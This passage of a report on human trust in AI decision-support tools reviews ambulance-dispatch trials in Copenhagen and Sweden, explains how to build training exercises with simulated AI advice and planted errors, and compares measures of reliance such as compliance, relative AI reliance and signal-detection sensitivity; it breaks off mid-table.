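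Factors other than trust may help explain why the Swedish tool had more influence than the Danish one. Alerts in Copenhagen arrived unrequested, and acting on one could tie up an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for advice, and following it did not require an extra ambulance. The compliance figure also excludes cases in which dispatchers did not want the advice and never pressed the button.

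### The same compliance at high and low confidence

The Swedish trial is especially informative about calibration because its red and orange markers showed dispatchers when the model was more likely to be right. Dispatchers with well-calibrated trust should have followed red recommendations more often than orange ones.

| | Red (high confidence) | Orange (low confidence) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
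| Dispatchers followed the tool | 81.7% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Tool's choice was correct | 78.5% | 67.4% | 72.2% |

Dispatchers followed the two kinds of recommendation almost equally often, and the 1.4-point difference was not statistically significant. The 11.1-point difference in accuracy was significant (odds ratio 1.77, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.62). In Lee and See's terms, the dispatchers' reliance showed almost no resolution.

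Dispatchers followed the tool 81% of the time, and it was right 72% of the time. This difference doesn't by itself show that they trusted the tool too much, because the choices they made when they overrode it were also often wrong. Had they followed every recommendation, they would have chosen correctly in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%, so overrides lowered accuracy on average. This estimate is post-hoc, meaning that the researchers had not planned the analysis before the trial. The tool group made about 126 overrides, and reversing all of them would have produced about 26 more correct choices overall.

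A second post-hoc estimate suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from overriding red recommendations. If dispatchers had followed every red recommendation but kept their actual choices in the orange cases, they would have been correct 71.8% of the time, almost as often as with full compliance. Overriding orange recommendations therefore reduced accuracy very little on average. Dispatchers could have done better by overriding just as often, but only in orange cases.

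The trial does not show why the colours made so little difference. Red and orange are both common warning colours, so some dispatchers may have taken red to mean a sicker patient when it meant the model was more confident. Spangler and colleagues report no test of how dispatchers understood the markers. The nurses' opinions may also have counted for more than the colour.

Some of the overrides counted as errors may have been good decisions. An elderly patient with a broken hip can be in severe pain with nearly normal vital signs, and the trial would count sending that patient the first ambulance as an error if another patient had a slight fever. The researchers had also weighted the model's four predictions so that the risk score would behave like the early warning score, which gives the tool some advantage in the comparison. Their other main measure combined the four outcomes and gave a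 similar result (69.6% correct with the tool and 63.0% without), but they had trained the model to predict those same outcomes.

Compliance did not change significantly over nearly four years. The odds that a dispatcher followed the tool fell by an estimated 2% each month (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001). If that decline were real, compliance would fall from 81% to about 77% in a year, so the result is weak evidence that compliance was stable. Dispatchers in the comparison group also did not get better at choosing over time, as they might have if using the tool had taught them which patients to worry about.

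Dispatchers also decided faster with the tool. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without advice. Spangler and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency. The time saved may also have come from shorter discussions with the nurses, who could have caught some of the tool's mistakes. The researchers had not planned this comparison either, and did not report what was said in those discussions.

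### How firm the evidence is

The improvement in the Swedish trial is borderline statistically significant. The researchers used random numbers to estimate some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that changing the starting number can change whether the result is significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed to include the trial in a doctoral thesis.

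Some dispatchers may also have repeated the random draw to see the advice. In 350 of the 1,845 draws, they sent no ambulance before making another draw that included the same patients, and 200 of those 350 had gone to the comparison group. The software always gave the same set of patients the same assignment, but a dispatcher could get a new draw by adding a patient. Repeated draws would suggest that dispatchers valued the tool, though they also weaken the randomisation. The researchers excluded these cases and found that patients in the two groups were still similar.

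Lee and colleagues rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". They searched up to 8 August 2026 and found no other randomised trial of AI in emergency medical dispatch. More recent work has mostly tested models on past calls. For example, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* describes a model that correctly identified nine of the 14 strokes that call operators had missed and ruled out stroke in nine of the 41 cases where they had wrongly suspected one. Because the analysis was retrospective, it cannot show whether operators would have believed the model.

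### What an exercise at each centre would need to teach

Neither trial tested a trust exercise or compared trained dispatchers with untrained ones. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more education to improve compliance. But compliance would be a poor training goal in Copenhagen, because a dispatcher can raise it by accepting false alerts.

A better goal would be for dispatchers to repeat the two questions after every alert, however unlikely an arrest seems, and then decide for themselves. Amann and colleagues propose a teaching module that covers how the system works, what its performance figures mean and how to respond to its recommendations. The module would explain why an alert that is usually false is still worth checking. Dispatchers would also need to practise checking while a distressed caller is talking.

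Exercise designers could base practice calls on the software's known mistakes. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) reviewed calls the software got wrong during the trial period. Callers had reported an unconscious patient in 28% of the false alerts, and another 13% concerned people who already showed irreversible signs of death. Among the cardiac arrests the software missed, the caller had described a completely different condition in 31%, the caller had said the patient was breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%.

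The software missed about 15% of cardiac arrests in the trial, and dispatchers may now be more likely to trust it when it gives no alert. During the trial, alerts were randomly suppressed, which gave dispatchers an extra reason to doubt a blank screen. That reason disappeared when Copenhagen put the tool into regular use in autumn 2020. An exercise should therefore include arrests that trigger no alert. It would also need more true alerts than dispatchers see in live service, where they might handle dozens of doubtful alerts before one proved correct. Instructors would have to explain this difference, or dispatchers could leave with too high an opinion of the tool.

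In Sweden, dispatchers would need to learn to treat red and orange recommendations differently. They could work through past situations where their choice differed from the tool's, and then see the patients' vital signs. Calls about difficulty breathing, infection or fever, and general problems in elderly people would be good to start with, because the model gave these patients priority more often than dispatchers did.

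Orange recommendations were still correct 67.4% of the time, so dispatchers should not learn to ignore them. For red ones, dispatchers could practise naming a specific reason before they override. A good reason would be information the model could not have used, such as a caller's gasps between words that a nurse heard but did not write down.

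## Building an exercise: scenario, simulated AI and debrief

To teach dispatchers to ask again about consciousness and breathing after every alert, a training officer has to show them alerts, some of them wrong, and see who asks. The officer first decides which behaviour should change, chooses cases in which it matters and determines the correct answers. The officer then scripts the tool's behaviour, including its mistakes. After the session, each dispatcher needs to see where they went wrong.

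Emergency services already have a method for much of this work. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a common approach to planning, running and evaluating exercises. The *HSEEP manual* (2020) gives general guidance for any hazard, so designers have to add whatever is specific to a decision-support tool. HSEEP remains in use, and a FEMA notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposed to keep collecting its standard after-action reports, which some FEMA grants require.

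### Stating the behaviour to change

Under HSEEP, an exercise objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In the manual's example, staff of the fictional Central City send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. "Dispatchers will trust the software appropriately" doesn't meet these criteria because observers can't see it happen. They could score a narrower objective: within 20 seconds of a cardiac-arrest alert, the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, then records a decision.

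The objective also has to count both following bad advice and overriding good advice as mistakes. If it only rewards catching the tool's errors, a dispatcher who rejects every alert gets a perfect score. Most of the advice in the exercise should therefore be correct, and the two mistakes should count equally against the participant.

### Choosing a format

HSEEP divides exercises into those where people discuss what they would do and those where they do it. In a tabletop exercise, which belongs to the first group, a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants talk it through. The second group runs from drills, which practise a single function, to full-scale exercises with real crews and vehicles. Researchers often use a cheaper format, the vignette, a short written or recorded case that ends in a decision. The ratings below are rough, since a good simulation can cost more than a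 small field exercise.

| Format | Realism | Decisions per person | Cost | Control over the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Low | Dozens in an hour | Low | Almost complete |
| Tabletop | Low | Few, mostly made by the group | Low | High, if the facilitator hands out the advice |
| Desktop or virtual-reality simulation | Medium to high | Several per incident | Medium, plus the cost of building it | High, but participants' choices can make scripted advice irrelevant |
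| Full-scale field exercise | Highest | Few | Highest | Low, because events can overtake the script |

The number of decisions matters more for a trust exercise than for most other exercises. An incident commander in a full-scale exercise might receive three recommendations in an afternoon, one of them wrong. Whether the commander follows that one is weak evidence of their habits. In a tabletop exercise, the most senior or most talkative person may decide for everyone. Tabletops are better suited to writing rules, such as who may override the tool and what they should record when they do.

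HSEEP recommends a series of exercises that become more complex over time. A dispatch centre could start with vignettes, where each person makes many decisions, and then move to a simulation to see whether people keep the new habit when a caller is shouting and a second phone is ringing.

### Correct answers that participants could have found

HSEEP planners write a "ground truth" document containing the scenario details that must stay the same throughout. For a trust exercise, it should also give the correct decision in each case and the supporting evidence a participant could have obtained at the time, so that a reasonable decision isn't marked wrong because the patient later collapsed.

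Experts may disagree about the correct answer to a case. For the study of trauma clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a surgeon and an emergency physician separately reviewed patients' charts to decide who had needed blood, and the researchers dropped the four cases on which the two disagreed. For neurosurgery, the researchers counted whatever the hospital had done as correct. That is a weaker standard, because surgeons sometimes operate unnecessarily or fail to operate when they should.

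Participants also need a way to discover each planted error, because following a bad recommendation they could not have checked does not show over-trust. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people, most with no experience of operating drones, direct simulated drones to tornado survivors. The software recommended flight paths, and the poor ones left the search area or crossed smoke that could damage the drone. Participants could click on a recommendation to see its path before accepting or rejecting it, or accept it without looking, and the software recorded which they did.

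This requirement is hard to meet with recorded emergency calls, because a recorded caller cannot answer a repeated question. One solution is to record the answers in advance and play them when the dispatcher presses a button marked "ask again". The designers can also use the button presses to see who checked.

### Scripting the simulated AI

HSEEP exercises that run in real time follow a master scenario events list, a timeline of what controllers will tell participants and what participants should do in response. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and related objective. Controllers in a "simulation cell" play organisations that are not taking part, for example by phoning in as the local hospital.

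A simulated AI is easy to add to this system as one more sender. Its entries need two extra columns, one for whether the advice is correct and one for what a check would reveal. In one entry, the software might show no alert at 10:42 although the patient is in cardiac arrest. The dispatcher should ask the caller to describe the breathing, hear that it is only an occasional gasp, and begin CPR instructions.

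The manual also provides for contingency injects, extra prompts that controllers use when an expected action does not happen. But if a controller posing as an ambulance crew radios to ask whether the patient is breathing, the dispatcher may correct the mistake, and the exercise loses the evidence of it. It is better to let the mistake stand until the debrief, unless doing so would derail the exercise for everyone else.

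A fixed script is enough to simulate alerts and risk scores. A tool that holds a conversation is harder to script, so designers may use a hidden human operator, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, a confederate played prerecorded answers in a robotic voice, in a set order. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes a less scripted version, in which an experimenter spoke and steered in a simulated spacecraft as "Alice", supposedly an advanced AI. The experimenter used a device to disguise their voice and played Alice for every team to keep the behaviour consistent.

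An operator who has to respond to medical events also needs medical knowledge. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), two physician assistants controlled a robotic supply cart during a simulated medical emergency, using lights or speech to help staff find equipment. The researchers trained them and let them practise first. Even trained operators may time their help differently from each other, and a tired operator may make a mistake that the designers did not plan. An exercise with a hidden operator should therefore record what the "AI" actually did.

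The main advantage of a simulated AI is that every participant can face the same mistake at the same point, even one the real tool makes only once a year. But the simulated tool may also fail in ways the real one does not. Dispatchers who learn to distrust it on calls about children gain nothing if the real software has trouble with background noise. Any opinion of the real software they have formed over months of shifts may also not carry over to an unfamiliar simulated tool.

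Testing the real tool avoids these problems, but its errors arrive unpredictably and an update can change them between sessions. A service can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running its real software on past calls, saving the output and replaying a selection that includes known errors. The advice is then authentic, and the designers control when it appears.

### Twelve trauma cases and a tool that was right 75% of the time

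The trauma study used a simulated AI, known answers and planted errors, and its results show how much depends on timing. Its 35 participants were clinicians from six American hospital systems, not dispatchers or ambulance crews. Twenty worked in surgery (mostly residents), ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care.

Each clinician worked online through 12 vignettes based on injured children treated at one hospital. In each vignette, a voice recording averaging about 90 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The clinician had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide which treatments the child needed. The researchers analysed two of those decisions, blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

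In three vignettes the clinician had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two decisions once the voice had finished.

Each clinician was therefore due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. The researchers chose this 75% accuracy to produce enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance without making clinicians distrust the system. They placed the wrong recommendations on decisions that a statistical model rated as borderline, where mistakes would look realistic. Clinicians knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

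| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | .01 |
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | .33 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | .15 |

Clinicians decided correctly more often with information and recommendations than with no support, and they took no longer. The benefit of information alone was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the study does not show that the recommendations themselves helped. In the vignettes with recommendations, even the answers clinicians settled on before seeing them were more accurate (64%) than answers in the vignettes without AI (56%).

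In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the researchers had prepared a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. These figures cover 34 clinicians and exclude one who had technical trouble.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Clinician moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| It appeared, and the final answer was correct | 132 | 36 |
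| It appeared, and the final answer was wrong | 69 | 34 |
| It appeared, but the clinician ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

Of the 34 wrong answers in the right-hand column, clinicians had chosen 26 before the advice appeared. Two changed from right to wrong afterwards, and six were first answers given after the advice. At most those eight can be commission errors produced by the wrong advice, although it may have discouraged some clinicians from reconsidering the other 26. Under-reliance was easier to find. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians kept a wrong answer in 51 cases and switched to the right one in 15.

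Judging by these counts, advice that arrives after most people have made up their minds is a poor test of over-trust, so a simulated tool should give its advice when the real one would. Recording what participants thought before they saw the advice also helps. Borderline cases make the tool's mistakes believable, but clinicians working without AI got nearly half of the decisions wrong, so it is hard to tell the tool's influence from ordinary error.

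The researchers chose an online study partly because in-person simulations take more time and money and require clinicians to be at the hospital. The online format was less realistic because each clinician decided alone, while a real trauma team includes colleagues who might question the advice or insist on it.

### Firefighters in virtual reality

Recent studies have put incident commanders in far more realistic settings, but have tested things other than reliance. In *Integrating Firefighters’ Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring* (2026), Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues recruited 63 commanders from professional and volunteer fire departments for the Austrian EMERDEC project. In virtual reality, each commander directed the response to a basement fire in a building where someone was missing.

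When a crew with breathing apparatus went in, a board showed the commander how long the crew had been inside and how much air each member had left. Some commanders saw an extended version that also showed each firefighter's physical strain as a coloured bar. The strain values were simulated, though in real use they would come from heart sensors. For some commanders the rescue went smoothly, while others received a Mayday call from their crew and then lost contact with it.

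The study measured mental workload by questionnaire. The extended board reduced workload when the rescue went smoothly and increased it when the crew had an accident (p = .02 for the interaction). Commanders were using the strain display for the first time, so practice might remove some of the extra load. The result still matters for trust, because an overloaded commander has less attention for checking a display.

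The reported scenario contained no deliberately wrong strain reading, so it could not show whether commanders would notice one. Designers could easily add one by keeping the strain bar green while a firefighter's air pressure fell unusually fast. A commander who compared the two would radio the crew. Koenczoel and colleagues suggest that commanders should ask questions when strain and air pressure do not match.

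A Slovak study, *Developing an Integrated Command-and-Control Training Environment for Fire and Rescue Services* (2026), put 23 working commanders through a wildfire, a chemical transport accident and a flood in virtual reality. They could switch map layers and drone images on and off while an instructor triggered events in response to their decisions. They rated the training's realism and their own preparedness higher afterwards than beforehand. The study had no comparison group and did not test how commanders handled wrong advice, so the higher ratings do not show that they became better at spotting a faulty map.

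Both studies used software that let an operator trigger events at chosen moments. A fire service with similar equipment would mainly need to add the planted errors and a record of who checked.

### Exercises about AI that do not test reliance

A service looking for an existing AI exercise to copy may find one that treats AI as a threat rather than as a decision-support tool. On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy organisation, held a tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, for public safety and federal officials. According to *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the scenarios concerned ways AI could delay emergency response or undermine public trust in responders. *Building Resilience to AI’s Disruptions to Emergency Response* (Reddish, 2025) lists threats such as AI-generated emergency calls, false reports and a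 cloned voice that orders a fire crew out of position.

In these scenarios an adversary uses AI against responders, and the right response is to verify the call or the order. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow their own software. Reddish, who works for the organiser, reports that 87% of responders surveyed beforehand were at most slightly concerned about AI disrupting operations, and that most participants were much more concerned by the end. Greater concern may have been the aim, but it doesn't show whether participants will rely on AI appropriately, because someone who leaves worried about AI in general may start to ignore a useful cardiac-arrest alert.

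In spring 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored three exercises that also differed from trust exercises. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes how emergency managers and other public safety staff in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle used cards to assemble ideas for future tools and discussed how people might misuse them. The exercises produced 13 technology profiles. Such a workshop can help a service decide what to buy, but it gives participants no AI advice against which to calibrate their trust.

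### An example for an ambulance dispatch centre

In this invented example, a dispatch centre has cardiac-arrest software like Copenhagen's and wants its staff to check breathing and consciousness on every call about a collapsed or seriously ill adult, whether or not the software raises an alert. Each dispatcher handles 20 simulated calls and, at the end of each one, decides whether to send the full cardiac-arrest response. At about two and a half minutes a call, the session takes 50 minutes.

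Ten calls have a clear line and ten have heavy background noise. The simulated software is right on nine of the clear calls and six of the noisy ones. It correctly gives an alert on eight calls and correctly gives no alert on seven. The other five calls contain planted errors, three of them false alerts and two missed arrests.

| Call | Line | Screen | Patient | What the caller says when asked again |
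|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Noisy | Alert | Drunk man asleep at a party | He is breathing steadily and has pushed the caller's hand away |
| 9 | Noisy | No alert | Man in cardiac arrest whose son says he is breathing | He gasps about once every ten seconds |
| 12 | Clear | Alert | Woman unconscious after a seizure | Her breathing is regular |
| 15 | Noisy | No alert | Woman in cardiac arrest whose neighbour, speaking little English, reports a fall | She does not wake and her chest is not moving |
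| 18 | Noisy | Alert | Man with chest pain | He is awake and answering questions |

The errors resemble some that Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues found in the Copenhagen software. The first four calls are free of errors, so dispatchers see the tool working before it fails, and the errors are spread out after that. Hartzler and colleagues instead alternated three-minute blocks of good and poor recommendations without telling participants. Blocks are useful for testing whether people notice that a tool has deteriorated, for instance after a bad update, while scattered errors are better for testing whether they check individual calls.

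Before the exercise, a few colleagues who will not take part handle the calls without the software. If half of them miss the arrest in call 15, then participants missing it with the software on is weak evidence of over-reliance, and the designers should make the recorded answers clearer.

Forty dispatchers then take part, split at random into two groups of 20. After handling the 20 calls, one group gets individual debriefs straight away, while the comparison group gets a talk of the same length on how the software works. Two weeks later, everyone handles 20 new calls with the same mix of errors. Half of each group gets the two sets of calls in reverse order, in case one set is harder. The comparison group gets its debrief at the end, so nobody misses the training.

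If both groups improve equally, the debrief probably added little beyond the practice. Each group makes 100 decisions on planted errors per session, enough to reveal a large difference between groups. Each dispatcher faces only five planted errors, which is too few to rank individuals because one unlucky call changes a person's result by 20 percentage points.

During the exercise, designers must keep it separate from live work. HSEEP requires clear labels on exercise messages and a plan for stopping if a real emergency occurs. In a dispatch centre, the labels prevent someone from sending a real ambulance to a fictional patient. Dispatchers should know that the software is simulated and may be wrong, but not how often or on which calls.

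### The debrief

HSEEP exercises usually end with a "hotwash", an immediate group discussion of what went well and badly, followed by a separate meeting of the controllers and evaluators. For a trust exercise, it makes sense to ask dispatchers first how often they think the software was right, because they can't give an unbiased estimate once they have seen the answers.

Each dispatcher then gets a private sheet showing, for all 20 calls, what the screen displayed, whether they asked again, what they decided and what was correct. One sheet might show that the dispatcher followed the false alert on call 5 without asking again, wrongly accepted the absence of an alert on call 9, and dismissed correct alerts on calls 3 and 14. The debrief should give the dismissed alerts as much attention as the other two mistakes, or the dispatcher will conclude that they should doubt the software.

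The instructor replays those calls and adds the caller's answers to questions the dispatcher did not ask. On call 9, the dispatcher hears the son describe his father's gasps. A dispatcher who asked, heard the answer and still decided wrongly needs different help, probably with recognising abnormal breathing.

Individual feedback is hard to reconcile with HSEEP's rule that evaluators should observe without attributing actions to named people. The rule helps participants speak freely, and it matters more in exercises with AI because some ambulance staff already fear that managers will use AI to judge their decisions. A service can share each dispatcher's sheet only with that dispatcher and the instructor, and put only group totals in the after-action report.

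Group totals also help find causes outside the individual. If 15 of 20 dispatchers miss the same silent arrest, the likely problem is the screen or the protocol. HSEEP's improvement plan lists a specific correction, a responsible person and a deadline for each problem. For example, the software team might have a month to add an indicator that distinguishes "no arrest detected" from "software not running".

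Designers who misled participants about the tool have to correct that too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants were told afterwards that the AI had been simulated. This explanation matters even more in a workplace, because staff who think they saw the real software fail five times in an hour will still believe that when they return to work.

### How many errors to plant

Designers disagree most about how often the simulated AI should be wrong. Suppose a real tool is wrong once in 50 calls. A 20-call session would then contain an error less than half the time, and a dispatcher would need about 250 calls, or more than ten hours, to encounter five errors. Planting five errors in 20 calls fits them into one session. Some designers object that dispatchers may learn the exercise's error rate along with the habit of checking, and return to live calls expecting one piece of advice in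 four to be wrong.

How serious this is depends on the tool. The Swedish dispatch software chose the wrong patient 28% of the time, so an exercise with 25% errors would be close to normal service. In Copenhagen, the same exercise could lead dispatchers to trust alerts too much, because eight of the 11 alerts in the example are correct, compared with only 17.8% of the real ones. It could also make them too suspicious when the tool gives no alert, because two of the nine calls without an alert in the example are cardiac arrests, compared with roughly one in 1,000 in service. The second comparison exaggerates the problem, because most real calls are plainly not about a cardiac arrest, but a single overall error rate would hide the problem completely.

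Suspicion does less harm when it leads to a quick check, such as one more question about breathing, than when it leads to an override. A commander who pulls a crew out of a building because the display was faulty in the last exercise may lose the chance to save someone. The debrief can reduce the risk by giving dispatchers the tool's real error rates, both when it raises an alert and when it doesn't, and by pointing out that four of the five planted errors came on noisy lines. It is more useful for dispatchers to learn to check noisy calls carefully than to conclude that the software is often wrong.

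A centre can also test whether its exercise has made dispatchers too suspicious of the software. Some weeks later, it could run a session in which the software is right on every call and count how often dispatchers reject its advice. If the trained group rejects more advice than a comparison group that has not yet been trained, the planted errors have probably done some harm.

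## Measuring reliance from decisions and checks

After an exercise with planted errors, the designers know what the tool advised, what each person did and what was correct. The easiest score to calculate from this record is compliance, but it is a poor measure of calibration.

Suppose two ambulance crews each decide whether 20 patients need a trauma centre. A tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation for each patient and is right for 15 and wrong for five.

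| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 15 of 15 (100%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 0 points | 60 points |
| Compliance | 100% | 65% |
| Correct decisions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Crew A has higher compliance, but crew B makes better decisions. The gap is the percentage of right advice a crew follows minus the percentage of wrong advice it follows. It is 100 points for a crew that follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and zero for a crew that follows both equally often.

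Crew B's 80% depends on taking the correct action every time it rejects wrong advice. With a yes-or-no decision, this always happens because only one other option remains. If the tool instead recommended one of several hospitals, the crew could reject a bad choice and then pick another bad one. Two such mistakes would leave crew B correct for only 70% of patients, a lower share than crew A's.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated the range of accuracy possible at a given rate of compliance for yes-or-no decisions. By their formula, a crew that follows 13 of this tool's 20 recommendations (65%) could be correct between 40% and 90% of the time. Its accuracy is 90% if all 13 are right, and 40% if they include all five of the tool's wrong recommendations.

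Mehrotra and colleagues note that an early study defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability. But a crew can follow a tool exactly as often as the tool is right and still follow the wrong recommendations. If the tool is right on 15 of 20 recommendations, a crew that follows 15 at random will be correct only 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 75% if it follows all 20.

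Reporting how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice also shows where an improvement comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from participants following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

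### Answers before and after the advice

The gap cannot show whether the tool influenced anyone. A crew that never looked at the screen, and was correct for 80% of patients whether the tool was right or wrong, would match 12 of the 15 right recommendations and one of the five wrong ones, the same scores as crew B.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance by having people answer, see the advice and then answer again. It counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because when they agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgement.

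Suppose crew B had given these first answers:

| Advice | Crew's first answer | Patients | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from such a record:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person changes after seeing right advice. For crew B it is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.
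- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps after seeing wrong advice. For crew B it is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%.

The tool helped crew B, which went from 14 correct answers to 16. The crew still kept three wrong answers after seeing correct advice, so it could have relied on the tool more. The one wrong recommendation it followed matched its own first answer, so the tool did not cause that mistake. A crew that ignored the tool's advice would have scored 0% and 100%.

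The ratios become unstable when people rarely make mistakes. If an experienced dispatcher's initial decision is wrong on only one call where the AI's advice is right, their relative AI reliance can only be 0% or 100%.

Other scores use the same two answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Crew B switched in two of nine, or 22%. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the tool's. An emergency manager who expects 1,000 evacuees, sees a forecast of 2,000 and settles on 1,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these scores describe how much people rely on advice, not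 whether they should.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Participants who saw no explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they were mostly reluctant to change their minds. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these figures don't support that for this group. With explanations, the gap between the two rates was about eight percentage points, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = .05).

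Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance in 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The participants included dermatologists looking for skin cancer and members of the public judging news headlines. When people's own answer was wrong and the advice was right, they adopted the advice 34% of the time. When their answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time and switched 20% of the time. They were therefore only 14 percentage points more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice.

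### When people cannot answer first

A cardiac-arrest alert may appear before the dispatcher has heard enough to form an opinion. Recording a first answer during a live call would delay help for the patient. An exercise can pause the call to record one, but the pause gives the dispatcher thinking time they would not have at work.

Asking for a first answer can also change what people do with the advice. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues) lists it among "cognitive forcing functions", techniques for making people think before they accept a recommendation. Using it to measure over-reliance may therefore reduce that over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may stick to an answer because they have already committed to it. In their reanalysis of an experiment on classifying everyday images,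 people who answered first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than those who saw its advice immediately.

Most of the research has this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked participants for a first answer.

A dispatch centre can measure reliance without asking dispatchers for a first answer. It can hide the tool's advice on some calls, as the Copenhagen and Swedish trials did, and compare decisions made with and without it. This shows the tool's average influence on a group, but not which individual decisions it changed. The centre can also log what the dispatcher had typed when the alert appeared, such as "fainted, breathing", as a record of the dispatcher's first answer.

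### Sensitivity and threshold

Two people can be equally good at recognising wrong advice and still reject very different amounts of it, because one needs more evidence than the other before overriding the tool. Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise wrong advice from the amount of evidence a person needs before rejecting it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to checking tasks in a test of how well employees work with AI.

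The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion, and that wrong recommendations arouse more on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong advice and for right advice, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is how suspicious a person must be before rejecting the advice. Both come from the rejection rates:

- d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)
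- c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Crew B rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, which gives a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. A more suspicious crew with the same sensitivity might reject 95% of the wrong advice but also about 48% of the right advice. The gap between its two rejection rates would be 47 points, compared with 60 for crew B, although it recognises errors just as well.

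By the same calculation, the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had a sensitivity of about 0.4 when the advice contradicted them. Berger and colleagues concluded that people don't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and use advice too little overall.

Training that only shifts people's threshold for following the AI improves one kind of reliance and worsens the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both results would be expected if the examples simply made people follow the AI more.

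These formulas work poorly for small exercises. Crew A rejected nothing, so its rejection rates were 0%, where z has no finite value. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. This gives crew A a sensitivity of 0.48, even though it did not distinguish between right and wrong advice. The error arises because there were three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

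### Weighing mistakes by the harm they do

Sensitivity gives equal weight to an unnecessary override and a missed emergency, but the two errors are rarely equally bad in triage, where responders decide which patients to treat or move first.

Suppose a tool tells crews at a train crash that each of 20 patients can wait for an ambulance, and it is wrong about five. A crew that follows the wrong advice leaves someone with internal bleeding waiting, while a crew that rejects correct advice gives a stable patient an early place in an ambulance. The exercise designers decide that the first error is 10 times as harmful as the second. A third crew, crew C, rejects all the wrong advice and most of the correct advice.

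| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 5 | 1 | 0 |
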